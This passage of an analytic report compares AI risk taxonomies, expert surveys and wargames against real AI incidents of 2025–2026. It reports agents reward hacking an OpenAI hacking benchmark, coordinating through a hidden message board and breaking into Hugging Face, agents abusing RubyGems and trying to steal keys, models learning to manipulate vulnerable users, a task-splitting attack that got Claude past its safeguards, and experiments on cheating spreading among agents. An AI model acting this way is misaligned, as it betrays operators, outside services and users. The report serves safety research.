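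The overlap is encouraging for anyone who wants the fields to work together, but papers in the same category may contain different failure stories. An ethicist and a safety researcher can both criticize a bad benchmark, the ethicist out of fear that a hospital will buy a biased product and the safety researcher out of fear that a company will release a deceptive model.

Safety and ethics papers have also become more similar on average over the years, mostly because safety papers moved towards the typical ethics paper. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh measured this by converting each paper's text into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that papers with similar meanings have similar numbers. They warn that AI writing tools may have caused some of the recent increase in similarity by making everyone's prose sound the same. Both fields have also turned to language models as a topic, so their papers may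 share more vocabulary without sharing more concerns. It would help to compare both fields with an unrelated one, such as computer graphics. If computer graphics papers had also become more similar to ethics papers, the writing tools would be the more likely explanation.

The coding also has weaknesses. No second person coded the papers independently, and a risk discussed only late in a paper wouldn't count. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left out "sociotechnical AI safety", a newer area that tries to bring social science into safety research, because the term's meaning is still unclear. That probably makes the fields look further apart than they are. They also didn't cover web forums such as LessWrong, where safety researchers have published some of their most unusual failure stories. Since the categories came largely from the papers, a risk that both fields ignored would probably never have become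 a category.

Neither study treats security experts or AI companies as separate communities, so these counts don't show which risks those two groups omit. Company research on generative AI has different gaps, including the risks of persuasive and addictive products.

### Two risks that few frameworks list

The AI Risk Repository counts lists of risks instead of papers, so it can show which risks a typical taxonomy leaves out. Slattery and colleagues searched academic databases and preprint servers, followed up citations and asked experts for suggestions. Their main search found 17,288 records, but software that learned from their early choices let them stop after screening 7,945. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Another 31 came from recommendations up to December 2025, for a total of 74.

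They then copied out each risk as the document described it and sorted the risks into 24 subdomains, grouped into seven larger domains. On average, a framework covered 8 of the 24 subdomains. The narrowest covered one and the broadest 20. No framework covered them all, so a company that used any single list as a checklist would have missed at least four kinds of risk. If lists chose their subdomains at random, even three average ones together would leave out about seven:

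24 × (2/3)³ ≈ 7

The real number would probably be higher, because published lists tend to repeat each other's headings.

Two subdomains were especially rare. Multi-agent risks appeared in 7% of the 74 frameworks, or about five. AI welfare and rights, which concerns how people should treat AI systems that might be sentient, appeared in two.

It is worth checking whether chance could explain gaps this large. If each framework covered a random third of the subdomains, the number of frameworks naming any particular one would be about:

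74 × 1/3 ≈ 25

The standard deviation, which measures how far such a number typically strays from its average, would be:

√(74 × 1/3 × 2/3) ≈ 4

Most subdomains should therefore appear in about 21 to 29 frameworks. A count of five is nearly five standard deviations below the average, and a count of two is even further below. The chance that a particular subdomain would appear in five or fewer frameworks is about one in 18 million. The chance that any of the 24 would be that rare is still less than one in 500,000.

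This calculation treats the frameworks as independent, and they aren't. Weidinger's team alone contributed several similar taxonomies. If, as an extreme case, the 74 frameworks were really 15 original lists with several near-copies each, 7% would amount to one original list. Each subdomain would have about a 2% chance of appearing in at most one of the 15, and the chance of this happening to at least one of the 24 subdomains would be about 37%. Heavy copying could therefore produce one gap like this by accident, though the chance of two would be only about 8%. Even an accidental gap would be a concern, because copying can spread an omission from one list to most of the others.

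Slattery and colleagues also report that more than 75% of the frameworks cover AI system safety, the larger domain that contains both of these rare risks. But a framework counts as covering a domain if it includes any of the domain's parts, and this one has six. A framework could qualify just by mentioning that AI models are hard to interpret. Social, economic and environmental harm, the other domain they highlight as appearing in over 75% of frameworks, also has six parts. The remaining five domains have two or three each.

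The frameworks attributed 42% of the risks to AI systems and 38% to people. The rest went into an "other" category for risks that came from people and AI together or had no clear cause. Few frameworks explained how people and AI cause failures together. Most of the risks (62%) arose after an AI system was deployed, and only 13% arose before. A list with so few risks from before deployment would not have prepared OpenAI for models that broke out of a test environment.

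### Why a rare heading may not be a blind spot

The chance calculation rules out very little, because nobody chooses headings at random. Some risks are more serious, more familiar or better understood than others, so uneven coverage is to be expected. We would have to rule out better explanations before calling a rare heading a blind spot.

The writers may have had good reasons to leave out AI welfare and the risks of several AI agents interacting. Thirteen of the documents were about large language models and ten about generative AI, so many of their writers were probably thinking of a person using a chatbot, and interactions between agents would have been irrelevant. Many writers may have left out AI welfare because they thought that existing systems can't suffer and that a list of risks should include only harms they could defend to a sceptical reader. Slattery and colleagues want the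 subject to get more attention until researchers can confidently rule out sentience. But their repository doesn't record why a document omits a risk, so readers can't tell from the count whether the risk was deliberately excluded or overlooked.

Timing probably matters too. All but five of the documents appeared after 2020, but AI agents came into wide use only in 2025, and researchers have only recently begun to experiment with large groups of them. The repository's data could test this explanation. If all five frameworks that include multi-agent risks were among the newest 15, a third of those 15 would include them, which is the average across subdomains. The gap would then be the result of a delay and already closing. If the five were spread evenly over the years, timing would not explain the gap well.

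Slattery and colleagues included only documents in English because they lacked the resources to find and translate others. Chinese or Brazilian writers may well worry about different things. But language is unlikely to explain the whole gap in multi-agent risks. For a third of all frameworks to name them, the repository would need at least 30 more lists, and every one of those would have to include the risk:

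(5 + 30) ÷ (74 + 30) ≈ 34%

The rule about single risks is more important. Slattery and colleagues wanted broad classifications, so they excluded documents about only one category of risk. This makes sense for comparing lists, but it means that the best work on a neglected risk may not be counted. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025), a long report, divides multi-agent failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. The defence agents that shut down their own network over a false alarm would be an example of miscoordination. Even if a report like this were included, it would count as only one framework, the same as a list that gave multi-agent risks a single line.

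Coding can also hide a risk, because Slattery and colleagues usually had one person assign each risk to the single most relevant subdomain. If trading algorithms trigger one another and crash a market, a coder could reasonably choose either multi-agent risks or lack of robustness. In the invented email leak, the mail screen that learned to trust the agent would probably be coded as a security risk. Some frameworks may therefore describe a multi-agent failure without being counted in the 7%. Having a second person code the risks, with several subdomains allowed for each, would show how often this happened.

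These explanations make it hard to claim that AI researchers as a whole have missed multi-agent risks. They have named the problem and written detailed causal stories about it. The count does show that people who rely on general lists are unlikely to come across those stories. Slattery and colleagues suggest that developers use the 24 subdomains as a checklist when reviewing a design and that auditors use them to plan tests. This would introduce multi-agent risks to many people who have never read a specialist report, and it would also test whether missing headings cause neglect.

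### What experts worry about

Rare coverage of a risk would matter less if experts thought the risk was minor. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate the same 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer the same questions over several rounds and see each other's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed them all. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the panel included university researchers, government policymakers, staff of AI safety institutes and risk managers from financial firms.

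For each risk they said they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The levels ran from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic, for example more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses). The ratings in the table assume that governments and companies carry on as they are. In a separate question, all the experts, whether or not they were specialists, chose the risks that concerned them most, up to three of the 24.

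| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Experts who chose it as a top concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 21.6% |
| Competition between developers or countries | 3.49 | 16.6% | Outside the top five |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 26.8% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 23.5% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | Outside the top five |
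| Disinformation and surveillance | Outside the top five | | 22.1% |
| Loss of a shared sense of reality | Outside the top five | | 21.6% |

The order of the top five means little, since their severity scores differ by only 0.05. The experts' concerns were also widely spread. An expert who picked three risks at random would choose any given one 12.5% of the time, so even weapons and cyberattacks were picked only about twice as often as they would be by chance.

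Multi-agent risks are in neither top five, and 93% of frameworks leave them out. But the experts gave each of the 24 risks, including this one, more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions. Of the 272 experts, 109 claimed expertise in multi-agent risks, compared with 84 for weapons and cyberattacks. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that one of them imagined 100 or 200 linked agents spread over several continents and warned that "no one would know what was going on".

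Multi-agent risks look neglected relative to expert concern, though the experts don't consider them the most urgent problem. They may be neglected partly because people disagree about who is responsible for them. Saeri and colleagues mention that experts disagreed about whether the companies that supply computing power and data should answer for these risks. A developer can plausibly say that its agent worked as intended and that the trouble began when someone else's agent replied to it. If every company reasons like this, none will put the problem on its list of risks.

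No such comparison is possible for AI welfare, because the severity scale covered ten areas of harm, none of which was harm to AI systems. Under the instructions, experts had to adapt the human rights column instead. They rated AI welfare low, but several said their ratings reflected confusion about the question, not a view that the risk was unimportant. Saeri and colleagues therefore left AI welfare out of their charts and warned readers not to treat its low score as a verdict.

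Competition and concentration of power are among the five most severe risks, but it is hard to tell how many frameworks cover them. Over 75% of frameworks cover the domain they belong to, but most of that coverage could be of other risks in the domain, such as environmental harm and job losses. Neither risk is among the topics that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found safety researchers or ethicists studying most, which hints that papers neglect them. The AI companies' frontier safety frameworks provide clearer evidence, since none of the three has a threshold for either risk. The experts and the companies disagree about what deserves a test, or about whether a company can test for it at all.

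Discrimination is the opposite case: it dominates the ethics papers but is missing from both of the experts' top-five lists. The experts estimated how bad each risk could become within five years, and a scale that runs up to a million deaths favours sudden disasters. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask them how much good another year of research would do, so the rankings don't show that ethicists study discrimination too much. Work on discrimination might prevent more harm per dollar than work on weapons, since a researcher can examine a biased system today and suggest a fix.

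The scale may also have understated harms from everyday products. Relying too much on AI, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots, ranked eighth among the experts' concerns but only 20th in severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that non-specialists may have been swayed by risks they had heard a lot about, or that experts cared about something the scale didn't capture. The second explanation seems at least as likely, because the ten areas of harm didn't include mental health or damaged relationships. An expert who feared widespread loneliness would have had to describe it as a physical injury, a financial loss or a violation of rights.

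The percentages are probably too high. Specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with good forecasting records do, and some panel members volunteered because they were interested in AI risk. The amount of exaggeration may also differ between risks, which would distort comparisons. Each risk had its own group of raters, from 34 people for environmental harm to 163 for a lack of transparency, and some fields may attract more worried people than others. Saeri and colleagues could check this by comparing how all 272 experts rated a few risks outside their own fields.

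A harder problem is that the people counting the risks relied on the same earlier list. Slattery and colleagues built their 24 subdomains by starting with the language-model risks that Weidinger and colleagues listed in 2022 and adding whatever didn't fit. The expert study used those 24 subdomains, and all five members of its core team had also worked on the repository. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used Weidinger's six main headings to group the risks in their ethics papers. Any agreement among these researchers about what is missing therefore comes partly from their shared starting point.

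Counts also have trouble detecting a risk that every framework omits. The repository can show that only two frameworks mention AI welfare, because those two named it. If neither had, the repository would have no subdomain for AI welfare and no gap to count, and the experts could have rated only the remaining risks. Their severity ratings had no equivalent of the "all other problems" branch available to car mechanics who judged a fault tree with missing branches.

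## Which real failures had the stories missed?

Someone had already described most of the pathways behind the best-known AI failures of 2025 and 2026. Safety researchers had written about AI agents that cheat on tests and chatbots that learn to manipulate vulnerable users, though hardly anyone had described in advance the flood of papers that overloaded a scientific archive. The people who had described a pathway were often in no position to block it.

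### A fair test

Testing the stories against a real failure starts with describing its pathway in a sentence or two. The next step is to find the earliest document in each community that contains this pathway and predates the failure. The match is "absent" if no document links this kind of cause to this kind of harm, "named" if a document makes the link without giving the steps, and "developed" if a single document gives the main steps in order. The steps must appear in a single document because a reader who knows the outcome could assemble almost any failure from pieces scattered across several.

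People who know how something ended tend to think they could have predicted it. Baruch Fischhoff, who later worked on the fault-tree experiments, demonstrated this hindsight bias in 1975. He had people read about a 19th-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told some of them an ending. Those given an ending rated it as more likely than other readers did, even when it was false. In the same way, someone who searches old AI papers after a failure will notice the sentence that fits and skip the dozens that don't.

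Vague matches make this worse. Suppose a taxonomy has headings for five of six real failures (83%), but also for 17 of 20 made-up ones (85%). Its headings are so broad that they would fit almost anything, so matching most of the real failures is not impressive.

A grade of "absent" is harder to establish than "developed", because one forgotten blog post can disprove it. The grades below are based on well-known documents from each community, so the "absent" grades are provisional.

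| Failure or warning sign | Safety | Ethics | Security | AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delusions and suicides linked to chatbots, 2025 | Developed, 2024 | Named, 2021; developed, 2024 | Absent | Named, 2024 |
| Hackers split up an attack so that Claude will carry it out, 2025 | Developed, 2025 | Named, 2021 | Named, 2025 | Named, 2023 |
| Claude Mythos Preview's jump in hacking ability, April 2026 | Developed, 2018 | Named, 2021 | Developed, 2018 | Developed, 2023 |
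| Agents flood RubyGems, May 2026 | Developed, 2016 | Absent | Named, 2025 | Named, 2025 |
| Agents break into Hugging Face, July 2026 | Named, 2025 | Absent | Named, 2025 | Named, 2025 |
| AI-written papers overload arXiv, 2026 | Absent | Named at most | Absent | Named at most, 2020 |

Safety researchers do best here, but the choice of cases favors them. Four of the six cases in the table involve hacking or AI agents, which safety researchers write about a lot. If all six were like Michigan's benefit fraud system, ethicists would be well ahead.

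### Two attacks foreseen and a flood that wasn't

Mythos Preview is the clearest case of the stories anticipating a real danger, though it was a warning sign and not yet a failure. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), whose writers came from both safety and security, had described how AI could automate the search for software flaws and the attacks that exploit them. OpenAI had tracked hacking ability in its framework since 2023. When Anthropic saw the jump in the model's hacking ability, it gave the model only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, while its practical gain in finding them was unclear. The earlier stories had described the kind of ability that emerged, but they couldn't have predicted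 when it would arrive.

The divided attack was also a good match for an earlier case study. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, describes how the hacking group GTG-1002 had Claude break an espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks, then gave these to other copies of Claude. Anthropic disclosed the campaign in November 2025. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* had included a case study in February 2025 on getting round safeguards by combining several safe models.

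Nobody had prepared the preprint server arXiv nearly as well. In its notice *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month from October 2026. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education.

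OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 listed spam and fraudulent academic essays among the possible misuses, which could be read as a prediction of this. But many people who send thin papers to arXiv aren't committing fraud. The harm comes from thousands of separate decisions to submit one more paper, and the cap also restricts careful researchers who write a lot. If vivid detail decides which stories spread, we would expect writers to leave out a failure with many small causes and no main character.

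### Chatbots that people relied on

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that he had broken its terms of use. Doctors and journalists also described people whose chatbots had agreed with increasingly delusional ideas. People who are already ill may turn to a chatbot, so these cases can't show how often the chatbot made things worse.

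Ethics taxonomies had named this risk without developing it. In their 2021 taxonomy, Weidinger and colleagues warned that people might rely too much on human-like chatbots. In a separate section on misinformation, they mentioned a test in which a chatbot built on GPT-3 agreed that a fictional patient should kill themselves. They didn't explain how months of conversation could lead from reliance to self-harm. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), from a team led by Iason Gabriel at Google DeepMind, explained much of this. By then the press had already reported the first death, the suicide of a Belgian man who had talked to a chatbot for weeks.

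The earliest clear warning about delusions came from outside all four communities. In a 2023 editorial, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard asked whether chatbots would cause delusions in people prone to psychosis. He suggested that a conversation could feel so real that it clashed with the user's knowledge that no person was on the other end. AI researchers could have asked psychiatrists about this risk, but the groups that wrote the lists included few of them.

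Safety researchers came closest to explaining why a chatbot would behave like this. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models to win approval from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate those users. When only 2% of the users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to pick them out and behave normally with everyone else.

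About five months later, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered people so much that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that its release checks hadn't included a specific test for flattery. The update came after Raine's death, so it can't explain that case. OpenAI had already named "emotional reliance" in its 2024 safety report on GPT-4o, so this was the mildest grade of omission, in which a story exists but nobody has turned it into a test.

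### An attack without an attacker

RubyGems distributes add-on packages for the Ruby programming language. In *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026) count more than 2,000 suspicious packages on 11 and 12 May 2026. RubyGems suspended new sign-ups for four days. In *Inside the RubyGems Supply Chain Attack*, the security company Mend described the flood as the work of thousands of "attacker-controlled accounts" and put the total at tens of thousands of packages, far more than Kitts and colleagues attribute to the agents.

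Security companies struggled to work out what the attacker wanted. The packages were collecting meeting calendars and agendas from the websites of London councils, which anyone could read for free.

In September, Kitts and colleagues concluded that the culprits were OpenAI agents doing web-lookup tasks. RubyDoc.info automatically builds documentation for new packages, and the agents had found that they could make the site run their code and fetch web pages for them. One agent labelled its own code a "malicious crawler". The agents also tried to steal users' access keys through a previously unreported flaw, but Kitts and colleagues don't know whether this worked.

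The evidence for OpenAI's involvement was circumstantial. Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names, and one gave a contact address that began with "openai". The programmer Simon Willison found it most convincing that these agents resembled ones OpenAI had already admitted were its own, looking up similar files with similar tricks. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI has since confirmed its agents were involved and called their tasks benign. RubyGems says it can't tell who wrote the packages.

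Security experts knew every technique in this attack, but their usual method starts with what an attacker wants, which didn't help here. Safety researchers had a better match in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which describes a robot that knocks over a vase while moving a box because nobody told it that the vase mattered. Some of its writers worked at Google and OpenAI, so AI companies could claim it too. RubyGems would be the vase if the agents were only trying to finish their lookups. OpenAI hasn't published the agents' reasoning, so the grade of "developed" could change. The attempt to steal keys is harder to explain as an accidental side effect.

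Kitts and colleagues report that OpenAI hadn't disclosed its role before September. Willison (2026), in a post also titled *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, points out that the company either missed the attack in its own logs or found it and didn't tell RubyGems. Either could happen without a very capable AI, and testing the model wouldn't reveal these failures.

### How agents that should have worked alone formed a group

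The break-in at Hugging Face began with a test of how well OpenAI's unreleased models could hack, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of them. Those tasks made up 22% of the set but 93% of those that agents discussed with each other.

Each agent was meant to work alone, but they could all reach the same internal store of software packages. An agent that was stuck left a request for help in the name of a folder, and others found it and replied. Greenblatt (2026) reports that investigators from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research later found that about 1,200 agents had used this message board and 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

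Within four hours, the agents had a cheat that worked on every task. They then spent days trying to get past a second check they believed the scoring software made. OpenAI's version of the software didn't make that check, so the extra work, including much of the attack on Hugging Face, was unnecessary.

OpenAI calls reward hacking a primary driver of the incident. It compares the agents with one from a decade earlier that was supposed to win a boat race but instead circled to collect the same targets for points. Identifying this pathway early was one of the safety community's best successes, because researchers found it in a toy example and it later appeared in systems that can break into a company.

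The older examples did not include hundreds of agents finding each other. Anderson nevertheless says that "None of this was unanticipated", and cites a warning in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that groups of agents could develop goals that no individual member has. The warning is relevant, but it would apply equally well to a price-fixing cartel or a stock market crash. It doesn't include the steps that mattered at OpenAI, where agents got stuck on impossible tasks, discovered a shared store and pooled their break-in methods. "Named" is therefore a fairer grade than "developed".

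The link may be missing because different researchers studied the two halves of the pathway that led to the incident, reward hacking and interaction between agents. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* explicitly leaves out risks that could arise in much the same way from a single system, including alignment. That left reward hacking to other papers, most of which studied one agent at a time.

People at OpenAI also missed a chance to stop it. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and the forbidden internet access. The leaders who dealt with an outage in early July didn't know how significant that sighting was. Their staff rebuilt the package store, which happened to erase the board, and the tests resumed. By 8 July, the agents had built a new board.

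Zenity's *Refused at the Worst Moment* explains that commercial AI models refused to help Hugging Face's defenders analyse the attack, because the models' safety filters couldn't tell a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face had to use an open model on its own hardware instead. In AI companies' stories, such filters are usually part of the solution.

### Two experiments on groups of agents

In November 2026, researchers published two sets of experiments on whether agents behave worse in groups. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code would always fail it. The instructions forbade writing code aimed at particular tests. An agent could fail the test, report it, or cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test expected.

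Some agents could also see a record of what their teammates had submitted. The results below are all for one OpenAI model, though they come from several experiments.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat and an honest teammate's warning | 82% |
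| An accepted cheat and a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

Catching a cheat helps, but the cheat still does harm if other agents can read it. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted a single cheat in each network. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

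It is less clear how long the habit lasts. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of agents that hadn't seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat, and 32% if it hadn't. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

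Vaid favors the explanation that agents treat an accepted cheat as permission. When agents working alone were told in one sentence that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, their rate of cheating rose to 44%. But agents can also learn how to cheat from the record, which would explain why many of them copied rejected cheats. A clearer rule might remove the permission, but agents could still learn the method unless the cheat was deleted.

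The experiments covered one type of task, and about 80% of the 20,111 agents ran on the same model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Another team had found an earlier Claude model more prone to copying cheats than an OpenAI model, so ranking the companies on this result would be unwise.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied a quieter failure. They asked either one agent or a team of nine to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team had a manager and eight programmers, each responsible for one part of the software. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

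Nobody could meet both goals. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so the software had to treat at least 27. Treatment cost $4,000 and sending a patient home cost $500. Even software that made no unnecessary treatments would cost:

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445 per patient

The agents therefore had to choose between saving money and saving lives, and the teams usually chose worse. With Claude Mythos Preview, the teams' software missed 16 or 17 more sepsis patients out of 28 than the single agents' software did, a gap of 59 percentage points. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 but only about 1 point for the less capable Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. Developers therefore can't predict how a team will behave from how capable its members are.

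Srinivasan and colleagues attribute the teams' lower scores to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. Agents in teams tested the finished software on real data less often than single agents did, so they were less likely to discover that it was missing patients. When they did discover it, they were less likely to fix it. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. The difference shrank to about 4 points among runs that were alike in testing, discovery and attempts at repair.

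This is decent evidence, but hindsight bias may have affected it. The AI model that read the transcripts and judged who had ignored a problem knew how each run had turned out. Srinivasan and colleagues told it not to reason backwards from the outcome and required it to quote evidence, which should help. The explanation also worked less well for the news task, where these behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap for only one model. All the models came from Anthropic, where two of the researchers work.

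Neither reviews by other agents nor a group chat reliably fixed the problem. The best remedy was to put one agent in charge of the safety of the whole system and have the manager write down what safe behaviour required.

None of the four communities had clearly predicted these results. The main idea behind both sets of experiments came from research on people. Vaid drew on studies of how people follow others in a group, and Srinivasan and colleagues drew on the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster and experiments with bystanders. Safety researchers had the nearest match for the first result, since they had studied reward hacking in detail and had named the spread of falsehoods and attacks through networks of agents. Other teams had shown earlier in 2026 that agents could pass reward hacks to each other.

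Ethicists came closest to the second result. In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied "the problem of many hands" to software, arguing that when many people build a system, it is hard to hold any of them responsible. She was writing about people, but the second result has the same structure. A team that had read both safety and ethics papers could have made the connection years ago.

AI companies had stories about autonomous agents but few tests of how groups of agents behave. Anderson found only one multi-agent evaluation, a simulated business competition, in the reports that companies publish with new models, apart from some basic capability tests in Anthropic's report on Opus 5. Few general risk lists mention multi-agent risks, so a company that relied on those lists would have had little reason to add more tests.

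### Why incident databases can't settle the argument

Counting incidents may be no fairer than searching old papers for predictions, because incident databases mostly record what journalists and researchers have noticed, and what they notice can change. In June 2026, a careful person would have recorded the RubyGems attack as misuse by unknown criminals. By late September, they would have had to reclassify it as misalignment, which would count in favour of a different community's stories, although nothing more had happened to RubyGems.

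Deaths and break-ins also get more coverage than slow harm. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that is:

800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1.2 million people a week

This doesn't mean ChatGPT harmed them, and it may have helped many. But a database built from news reports contains only a tiny fraction of such conversations, and those are probably not typical.

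Failures that people prevent can also go unrecorded. If the organisations that received Mythos Preview early have repaired their software, some of the attacks that security experts feared will never happen. The experts' story would then look exaggerated when compared with a database, because people had acted on it.

Databases are least useful for events that haven't yet been possible. Suppose a story says that an AI will seize power once it is far more capable than any system built so far. In 2026, we would expect to find no such takeover whether the story is true or false. In terms of odds:

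odds after looking = odds before looking × (1 ÷ 1)

The database leaves the odds unchanged, but related incidents can still test parts of the story. The Hugging Face incident is evidence that agents will cooperate against their operators' wishes, but not that they could keep power if people tried to take it back. A story with a date is easier to test, because it becomes less credible if the date passes and the predicted events haven't happened.

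Before each experiment, Vaid recorded a range of expected results for every hypothesis and decided how to analyse the data. Safety researchers, ethicists, security experts and AI companies could each borrow this method by writing down which failures they expect over the next two years, with the main steps and a probability for each. Later readers then wouldn't have to guess what a vague sentence had meant.

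## Do tabletop exercises reveal pathways their designers left out?

In a tabletop exercise, people act as governments, companies or other parties in an unfolding scenario run by a facilitator. These exercises should be good at finding missing pathways, because players can take the scenario in directions that its writer wouldn't have thought of. But most published results are about how people respond to a crisis that the designers had already described.

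An exercise should count as revealing a new pathway only if it produces a chain of causes that its designers hadn't already written about, and someone has checked this by comparing a record of the game with the designers' earlier work. Without that comparison, a facilitator who remembers a surprising game can't be sure whether the pathway was new or the players acted out a familiar one in an unusual way.

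### Who decides what happens

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes Intelligence Rising, a game about a race to build advanced AI. Four teams usually play the American government, the Chinese government and two technology companies, such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn covers two years. A team may take two policy actions, which can be anything its players think of, and decides how to use its AI research effort. Teams can keep their choices secret, and they all commit to their actions before learning what the others have done. The facilitator then works out the results.

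If the American team tries to nationalise Microsoft, the facilitator may make the team overcome opposition in Congress or a legal challenge from the company. Research is more rigid, because it follows a "technology tree" that the designers drew beforehand, in which each advance unlocks the next. The top of the tree is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team builds it, a dice roll helps decide whether it is safe.

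RAND, a non-profit that researches public policy, gives its players less freedom. In its "Day After AGI" exercises, 10 to 16 people spend two hours advising the US president on a crisis. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual task as well as a person.) RAND's staff write both halves of the crisis beforehand, so the players' advice in the first half doesn't change what happens in the second.

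| Stage | Intelligence Rising | RAND | Room for a new pathway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | Designers choose the teams and draw the technology tree | Staff write the crisis | None |
| Play | Teams try any policy they can think of | Players recommend responses | A lot in Intelligence Rising, little at RAND |
| Results | The facilitator rules, sometimes with dice | Staff have already written the next turn | Only if a facilitator finds the idea plausible |
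| Write-up | Facilitators look for recurring storylines | Note-takers listen for key issues, missing capabilities and missing plans | Only if someone writes it down |

Pathways that players raise can be lost in the write-up, the easiest stage to overlook. If a player at RAND says the crisis would probably have started some other way, the note-taker has no obvious heading to put the remark under.

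### Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising

Gruetzemacher and colleagues cover 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Their findings come from the three senior facilitators, who had also helped design the game and co-wrote the paper. The fourth co-author, Alexander Saeri, led the discussion in which the facilitators shared what they remembered.

They identified 12 groups of recurring storylines. One of the most common events was the theft of a model or the research behind it. Players who had done well for most of a game often discovered near the end that a rival had copied their work. The race also tended to have several winners, because more than one team often reached the most advanced AI on the final turn. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, one company is ahead.

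Having several winners made a good ending less likely. Each winning team rolled separately for safety, and one unsafe system was enough to spoil the outcome. Suppose each system has an 80% chance of being safe. With three winners, the chance that all of them are safe is:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 51%

In quite a few games, the runner-up attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Teams rarely agreed to slow down or share the work, and when they did, someone often cheated. No team that had built the most advanced AI held it back because of safety concerns, although facilitators offered that choice in almost every game. Real companies may be more careful. Anthropic, which had much more to lose than a team in an afternoon's game, paused the general release of new advanced models in late 2026.

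We can check whether any of these storylines were new by comparing them with the designers' earlier account. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes more than 30 earlier events, most of which had few fixed rules, and lists 21 topics that had come up.

| Storyline in the later games | In the 2020 account? | Rule that encourages it |
|---|---|---|
| Teams steal models and research | Yes, as espionage and secret research | Teams can act in secret and build up "cyber power" |
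| Companies side with their own governments | Yes | Companies and governments from the same country play side by side |
| Disrupted chip supplies slow AI down | Yes, as the hardware supply chain | Research depends on computing power |
| The runner-up attacks the leader | Partly, as sabotage | Teams have military and cyber strength to use |
| Several teams win together | No | A published breakthrough helps everyone, and the facilitator can introduce one |
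| American elections upset agreements | No | The facilitator holds an election every two turns |

Two storylines therefore look new, but it is doubtful that either is. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* had already discussed worlds with several dominant AI systems, so safety researchers knew the idea even if the designers hadn't put it in their paper. The designers must also have thought elections mattered by the time they wrote a rule for them. The players still added something useful by showing how much a change of president could damage other countries' trust, since safety researchers' stories rarely include an ordinary election as a cause of disaster.

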